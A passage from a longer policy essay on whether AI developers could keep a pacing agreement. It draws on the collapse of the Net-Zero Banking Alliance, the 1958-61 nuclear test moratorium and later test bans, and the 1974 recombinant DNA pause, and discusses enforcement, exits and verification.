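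Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee investigated whether climate alliances broke antitrust law. In June 2024 their staff published a report accusing a "climate cartel" of collusion, though it dealt mainly with investors. In November 2024 Republican-led states sued asset managers including BlackRock and State Street, accusing them of colluding against coal. The states cited the companies' membership in net-zero groups as evidence, according to TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage* (2025). BlackRock left the asset managers' equivalent of the banking alliance in January 2025, and that group soon suspended its activities, ESG Dive (2025) reported.

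As far as is publicly known, no court ruled that the banking alliance was illegal, but the threat of such a ruling was enough to make membership risky. The banks had publicly joined a group with common rules, which is clearer evidence of an agreement than the public evidence in the suit against the AI developers. The alliance maintained that each bank made its commitment "individually and voluntarily", as UNEP FI put it. A bank that left could keep all its targets and still remove the most obvious evidence against it.

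Leaving the alliance did not end the political pressure on banks. A 2021 Texas law against giving public contracts to companies that boycott the oil and gas industry let state officials threaten banks that made money selling bonds for Texan cities. In January 2025 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, cited the banks' departures while threatening them over their other environmental commitments, according to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo banks risk zombie net zero targets*. That August, 23 attorneys general accused the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, of breaking antitrust law.

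Changemakr reports that none of the first banks to leave gave an official reason, while ClimaTalk's *Dropouts* says that US banks cited political backlash, legal risks and growing obligations. Citigroup and Morgan Stanley said they remained committed to net zero, and the Canadian banks said they would continue their climate work outside the alliance.

Politics may be only part of the explanation. Allison Fajans-Turner of the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, said in Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025) that banks were having second thoughts because they would soon have to produce detailed plans for meeting their targets. The founding members' four-year deadline for having their targets checked also fell in April 2025.

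### How one exit led to the next

Each bank that left could make membership more expensive for the others. Suppose officials can impose $60 million a year in legal and political costs on an alliance of six banks, divided equally among those that remain. Each bank initially pays $10 million. The banks value membership at $9 million, $11 million, $14 million, $19 million, $29 million and $59 million. The first bank would leave because membership costs more than it thinks membership is worth. The other five would then pay $12 million each, so the second bank would leave too, and the rising cost would drive out the rest one by one.

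Only the first bank wants to leave at the start. After it leaves, the others must pay $12 million each, which is too much for the bank that values membership at $11 million. The remaining four then pay $15 million each, so a third bank leaves, and the departures continue until no bank is left. If the first bank had valued membership at $11 million instead of $9 million, all six would have stayed. The numbers are invented, but an alliance can collapse this way even though nearly every member was willing to pay the original cost.

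Exits can also make staying less useful. When Barclays left, it said that most global banks had gone and that the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. This is the clearest statement by a large bank that other banks' departures influenced its own.

Hartanto and colleagues also studied the share prices of 102 listed banks around the exits from December 2024 to August 2025. Shares of the banks that left gained nothing on average, but shares of the remaining members fell on several exit dates. The researchers conclude that investors saw membership as more costly once the alliance was losing credibility. Other news could have affected shares on those dates, and *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) found no significant reaction to exits.

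The six large US banks might have left even without influencing one another. Trump was due to take office on 20 January 2025, which gave them all the same reason to leave by the same date. This kind of common shock was a risk noted in the five-developer calculation. The later exits are better evidence that departures spread, because they happened over several months and in several countries. But most of the foreign banks also did a lot of business in the United States, so American officials could put pressure on them directly.

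### What happened to the banks' own targets

Some banks kept their targets while they belonged to the alliance and weakened them after leaving, as we would expect if a collective promise protects its members from pressure. Others weakened theirs while they were still members.

| Bank | Left the alliance | Change to its own targets or policies |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | December 2024 | Dropped its bans on financing new coal projects and Arctic drilling about a year before leaving |
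| Morgan Stanley | January 2025 | Loosened its 2030 targets in October 2024 |
| HSBC | July 2025 | In February 2025, postponed net zero for its own operations and suppliers from 2030 to 2050 |
| UBS | August 2025 | In March 2025, postponed net zero for its own operations from 2025 to 2035 |
| Wells Fargo | December 2024 | Dropped its net-zero goal for lending and its 2030 sector targets in February 2025 |
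| Goldman Sachs | December 2024 | Had replaced its coal and Arctic bans with case-by-case checks by mid-2026 |
| JPMorgan Chase | January 2025 | Had done the same by mid-2026 |
| RBC and Scotiabank | January 2025 | Had withdrawn their sector targets by October 2026 |
| First Abu Dhabi Bank | Stayed | Kept its 2030 targets for eight sectors but changed the baseline |

The information on Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan comes from *Banking on Climate Chaos*, an annual report by campaign groups, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Voluntary Pledges 'Aren’t Working,' Report Shows* (2026). The groups judge that 12 of the 15 North American banks they studied now have no meaningful commitments on fossil fuels. They also argue that the alliance's collapse freed banks to weaken their policies further. The collapse may explain the later changes, but it can't explain those in the first four rows of the table.

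The London School of Economics' annual assessment of large banks found that net-zero commitments had declined more than any other part of the banks' climate policies, but that many banks still had targets for oil and gas, electricity, cars and steel (summarised in Asianet Newsable, *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges*, October 2026). First Abu Dhabi Bank, whose sustainability chief chaired the alliance, said in a company statement that it is on track for 2030 (Zawya, *FAB unveils net zero transition plan in 2026 transition pathways update*, 2026). It now measures progress from 2023 instead of 2021.

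In a broader survey, the share of financial institutions with net-zero targets for the emissions they finance rose from 15% in 2023 to 22% in 2025 (Husing, Moraes and Macfarland, *2025 could mark a tipping point for the low-carbon energy transition*). The sample includes asset managers and other financial companies as well as banks, and few of the North American companies had such targets.

Banks' individual promises had mixed results under the pressure that ended the collective pledge. The banks that gave up the most were mainly North American, while European banks scored best in the London School of Economics' assessment. The assessment attributes the European banks' scores partly to EU rules that make banks disclose the emissions they finance and their exposure to high-emission sectors. A European bank that dropped its targets would still have to publish these figures. European banks also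 faced less hostility from their own governments, so the disclosure rules may explain only part of the difference.

The alliance required its members to set sector targets, so some of the targets that banks still have after its dissolution might not exist if those banks had never joined.

### Did membership change what banks lent?

The banks' targets may have required very little of them. Sastry and colleagues tested this with confidential European Central Bank records of loans to euro-area companies from 2018 to 2023. Of the 331 banking groups in the records, 34 had joined the alliance.

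They compared how members and non-members changed their lending to the same companies. If a steelmaker borrows from both kinds of bank, a fall in its need for credit should affect both loans. If the member's loan shrinks more, the bank is probably responsible. They then compared this difference in the sectors members had targeted with the difference in other sectors, in case members were changing all their lending for an unrelated reason.

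After banks joined the alliance, their lending to targeted sectors rose by 1.2% relative to non-members' lending. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.7% to a rise of 5.1%, so a large cut is very unlikely. Members also did not reduce their worldwide lending to mining, oil and gas companies relative to non-members. Companies that borrowed mainly from members were no more likely to set climate targets.

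The evidence on emissions is less precise. Among 844 companies in the EU's carbon market, those that borrowed mainly from members cut emissions by about 1.5% more than the others, but the confidence interval runs from a 7% cut to a 5% rise. The alliance could have achieved a useful reduction without the study detecting it. The data also end in 2023, when ten of the 34 members had not yet set a sector target, and the first targets were not due until 2030.

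Membership did benefit the banks, whose ratings for environmental and social conduct rose by more than half a grade after the alliance began. According to The Japan Times (2024), lending to the targeted sectors fell by about 20% after 2018 at both members and non-members, so members could often report progress without lending differently from non-members.

Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2% when they joined, which suggests that shareholders initially expected the pledge to be expensive. The share prices of banks that joined later did not change significantly.

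Total lending to fossil fuel companies also started to rise before the alliance broke up. According to *Banking on Climate Chaos*, lending fell for two years after 2021, then rose to $869 billion in 2024. Nearly every member stayed in the alliance until December of that year. Lending rose again in 2025, to $906 billion.

So the alliance seems to have asked little of its members, yet it collapsed because belonging to it became a greater burden than meeting its requirements. A bank could escape that burden by leaving and still keep its targets, whereas a bank with only its own targets had no group to leave. The alliance's failure is therefore weak evidence about how long banks, alone or together, would keep a promise that required them to turn away profitable business.

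A pacing agreement among AI developers could lose members even faster than the alliance did. JPMorgan lost no customers when Goldman Sachs left, but a developer that left a pacing agreement could immediately start to overtake those that stayed.

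## Two earlier pauses: nuclear tests from 1958 and gene-splicing research from 1974

A pacing agreement would ask AI developers to put off something they badly want to do. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance hardly asked that of its members, but rivals have agreed to it at least twice. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, began a pause in testing that lasted until 1961. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that joined genes from different organisms. No court or regulator could enforce either pause. The nuclear pause ended when the Soviet Union broke it, while the biologists ended theirs together after agreeing on safety rules.

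### Thirty-four months without a test

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. President Eisenhower (1958), in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, complained that the Soviet promise came in "bold headlines" while the "small type" let Moscow test again if Washington did.

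That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that an inspection system could detect tests. On 22 August, Eisenhower (1958) offered in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. A treaty could then extend the halt one year at a time if inspections were working and wider arms control talks were progressing.

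Both sides hurried to test before the talks opened on 31 October. The United States carried out 37 tests in about seven weeks and still had to stop before finishing its series. AI developers would have the same reason to rush if they knew the start date of a pacing agreement.

The Soviet Union tested for a few days after the talks began. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared on 7 November that this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the halt "for the time being". His decision kept the pause from ending in its first week, and the Soviet Union then stopped testing too.

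No inspectors checked whether countries kept to the pause. Tests in the air scatter radioactive dust that other countries can detect, but underground tests are easier to hide. The Geneva experts had based their conclusions about underground tests largely on a single explosion, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Meeting*. American tests that October then suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The United States also prepared for the pause to fail. Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, ordered preparations for a limited series of tests to begin no earlier than February 1960, according to his *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*.

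By late 1959 some American politicians wanted to resume testing. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, argued on television that the country could not afford to fall behind, Time reported. Washington had extended its one-year halt to the end of December. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the United States would then be "free to resume", although it would give notice first and continue laboratory experiments (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). Some of those experiments came close to being tests. In 1960 and 1961 scientists at Los Alamos set off about 35 tiny nuclear reactions that Washington did not count as tests, each releasing less energy than a pound of explosive.

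The United States then held off testing for another 20 months without promising to. It still hoped for a treaty, and neither side wanted the blame for restarting. The Soviet Union had promised in August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did.

France had not joined the pause. It tested its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Because France belonged to NATO, the Soviet Union could claim that a Western power had broken the condition, and in May 1961 it warned that French tests might force it to resume. On 30 August, just over two weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, Moscow announced that it would test again, and it did so on 1 September. In October it exploded the largest bomb in history, equivalent to about 50 million tonnes of TNT.

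Four French tests hardly threatened the Soviet arsenal, so they look more like an excuse for resuming tests than the cause. The crisis over Berlin and the wish to try out new weapons were probably more important. If a pacing agreement let members leave whenever any outsider went ahead, they would have an equally convenient excuse.

Secret preparation gave the Soviet Union a head start when testing resumed. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the air. Countries carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year, so the pause may have postponed many tests rather than prevented them.

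### A treaty that let testing continue underground

Negotiators had been discussing control of nuclear energy since January 1946 (Bechhoefer, 1973, *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect*). By early 1963 the main obstacle to a complete test ban was inspection. The Soviet Union would allow three visits a year to suspicious sites on its territory, while the United States wanted seven. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, 34 US senators proposed a partial ban in May and wanted the United States to stop testing in the air and under water even if the Soviet Union refused.

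The three powers agreed on a partial ban that July and signed it on 5 August. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which came into force on 10 October 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* explains that the treaty permits underground tests as long as they don't spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

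The treaty created no inspection body. Countries check on one another with satellites, air samples and seismometers, which works because tests in the air are hard to hide. The negotiators left out the tests that required inspectors, which removed the dispute that had blocked a wider ban.

The treaty has no end date, but a party can withdraw without anyone's permission if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice, according to the text that NTI reproduces. This is a weak restriction, but the Soviet Union gave only two days' warning in 1961. Three months would give rivals time to prepare their own tests, which would reduce the advantage of leaving first.

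No party has withdrawn from the treaty in 63 years. France and China never joined, and France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. The parties have mostly complied, but some American and Soviet underground tests leaked radioactive debris across borders. In 1979 an American satellite also recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, which many experts attribute to a secret test by Israel, a party to the treaty. No country was penalized for the leaks or the suspected test.

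The treaty lasted much longer than the moratorium but required much less. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after signing it than before, nearly all of them underground. President Kennedy had won his military chiefs' support partly by promising a vigorous underground testing programme. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that lasting treaties may be shallow, although the treaty did prevent most of the fallout from testing by the two largest nuclear powers. It also made the biggest bombs impractical to test.

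### Restraint without a treaty in force

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing again, this time on its own. Mikhail Gorbachev invited the United States to join, but it refused and kept testing. The Soviet Union extended its halt several times and resumed testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months. The earlier joint pause had lasted nearly twice as long. This is one of the closest comparisons between a collective and a unilateral pause, but it is weak evidence because relations between the two countries had changed so much in between.

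The present halt began as the Cold War ended. Gorbachev declared another moratorium in 1991. In 1992 the US Congress suspended American tests for nine months, and every president since has continued the halt. In 1996 countries adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. It can't come into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them still haven't, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

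| Country | Last known test | Position on the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, now Russia | October 1990 | Ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | November 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | September 1992 | Signed only |
| France | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | July 1996 | Signed only |
| India and Pakistan | May 1998 | Never signed |
| North Korea | September 2017 | Never signed |

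The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it has gone without testing for longer than France, which has. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose, but no court could make a nuclear power comply. Even so, countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that North Korea carried out six of those.

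Self-interest explains some of this restraint. The United States has carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, so it has the most data for the computer simulations that now replace them. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that experts warned in November 2025 that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. The United States therefore gives up less by not testing than China does, since China has carried out only about 45 tests. But each country also knows that the others can resume testing if it does. Russia said in 2025 that it would resume only if the United States did so first, which follows the same logic as the repeated game between two developers.

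Good monitoring also makes the threat of retaliation credible. A worldwide network of sensors already operates, although the treaty that created it is not in force. Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that runs the network, says it can detect even a relatively small weapons test anywhere.

Very small explosions are harder to detect. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the campaign group the Arms Control Association, describes an American accusation that China carried out a very low-yield test in June 2020. The monitoring network's data are inconclusive, and inspectors have no right to examine the site unless the treaty enters into force. Countries have stopped testing without a binding treaty, but the lack of one makes it harder to settle accusations that could persuade them to start again.

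The halt is now under more strain than at any time since the 1990s. President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and has threatened to test "on an equal basis". Kimball said in October 2026 that no state was openly violating the ban. In November, Trump and the Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

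### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had been working with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium widely used in laboratories and also found in the human gut. Berg couldn't be sure that his staff were safe, so he put off further work. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that by the summer of 1973 other scientists, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had inserted a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and that biologists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

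In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked scientists to be cautious about adding other animal DNA to bacteria, but not to defer it. The 11 signatories acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work.

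The scientists who called for the pause set no end date. They proposed that it last until researchers had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and that an international meeting early the next year discuss what to do. In their letter, they also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of the research, to set up a committee and devise rules.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and invited lawyers and 16 journalists. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) includes an account by one of four non-scientists there, whose job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. The scientists therefore had to consider their own futures as well as public safety.

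Most of them agreed to resume work under precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they needed airlocks, showers and bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Scientists kept deferring a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs. The pause had lasted seven months for most of the work.

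The National Library of Medicine reports that scientists "universally observed" the pause, despite protests. The pause was short, and only a few laboratories could do the experiments. The signatories included those with the most to gain from continuing, among them Boyer and Cohen. Many of the scientists knew one another. Berg had discussed the hazards with about 80 colleagues at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. The NIH funded most of the American research, so a scientist who ignored the pause would have risked future grants.

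Some scientists thought even modest precautions would hold back research too much. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier meeting that they would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer, so "it behooves us to accept some risk". No company yet had a product to delay, but Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, and the technique eventually earned Stanford and the University of California more than $250 million.

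### How the NIH tightened and loosened its rules

The NIH issued its rules in July 1976. They combined four levels of laboratory security with three levels of biological protection. The middle level of biological protection required scientists to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules.

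Competition soon put the rules under pressure. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard team to copy the insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the breach became public and led to a Senate hearing.

The rules also didn't bind companies that took no NIH money, though many said they would follow them. In 1978 the new company Genentech produced human insulin using synthetic genes, which let it avoid the strictest precautions. The Harvard team had to take its human insulin experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, passed a local law in 1977.

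Meanwhile, scientists found that most of the experiments were much less dangerous than they had feared. For example, when researchers put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, it was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH first substantially relaxed the rules in December 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

The original rules had lasted about 29 months, almost exactly as long as Anthropic's promise to pause. The rules changed because biologists had evidence that the danger was smaller than they had thought, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models were becoming more capable.

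The biologists who benefited from looser rules also helped judge that evidence. In a 2025 article in *Science*, the historian Benjamin Hurlbut criticises Asilomar as a model because scientists governed themselves. He argues that this secured their autonomy in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them. Asilomar also focused on laboratory accidents and largely left aside the ethics of altering people's genes. A pacing agreement that AI developers wrote for themselves would be open to the same criticism, even if its safety rules were sound.

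### Do these precedents apply to AI?

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) calls the biologists' measures effective and cites earlier research by Katja Grace, who found several similarities between the concerns at Asilomar and those about AI, including that both involved new risks that were hard to reason about. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that Asilomar shows scientists can control risky research without giving up progress. It quotes Berg, who recalled in 2008 that 33 years of experiments had produced no public health hazard.

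That record could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was small. The second explanation fits better, because the experiments remained safe after the NIH removed most of the precautions. AI developers can't count on the danger being small in their field too. Biologists who show that a weakened bacterium is harmless can apply that finding to later experiments with it, but the safety of one AI model is weaker evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

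AI researchers have deliberately followed the biologists' example. In 2017 they met at Asilomar to write principles for AI, which the 2023 letter calling for a pause cited. More than 10,000 people, including Musk, had signed the letter when Quartz reported on it, but no leading developer paused. The biologists needed only 11 signatures because the signatories could stop the experiments themselves. Most people who signed the 2023 letter were not training large models, and Musk was setting up xAI.

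AI also has no funder like the NIH. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a proposal that companies renting out computing power keep records and enforce rules. These companies could stop serving a developer, much as the NIH could stop funding a laboratory. But Google both rents out computing power and builds frontier models, so it would be policing its competitors. A developer with its own data centres would not depend on such a supplier.

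The nuclear precedent fits better in some respects, because in both cases a few powerful rivals have much at stake. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that arms control agreements, which usually depend on the threat of retaliation, work better when the line between what they allow and forbid is clear. A nuclear test in the atmosphere is easy to define, unlike the "significantly greater" capabilities that would trigger Amodei's proposed waiting period.

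A treaty that preserves one country's lead may also look unfair to its rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews lessons from the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its bombs only after international controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. China makes a similar argument today against joining nuclear reduction talks, since its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The same objection would be an obstacle to current proposals for coordinating the pace of AI between countries. But unequal agreements don't always fail. China has gone 30 years without a known full-scale test, even though the halt preserves the American lead in test data.

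*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) focuses on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because outsiders could check it relatively easily. Huge training runs would then be like atmospheric nuclear tests, and research that models do inside a company would be closer to underground tests. An agreement that limited only those training runs could last for decades while developers shifted more of their effort to using AI to improve AI, just as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.
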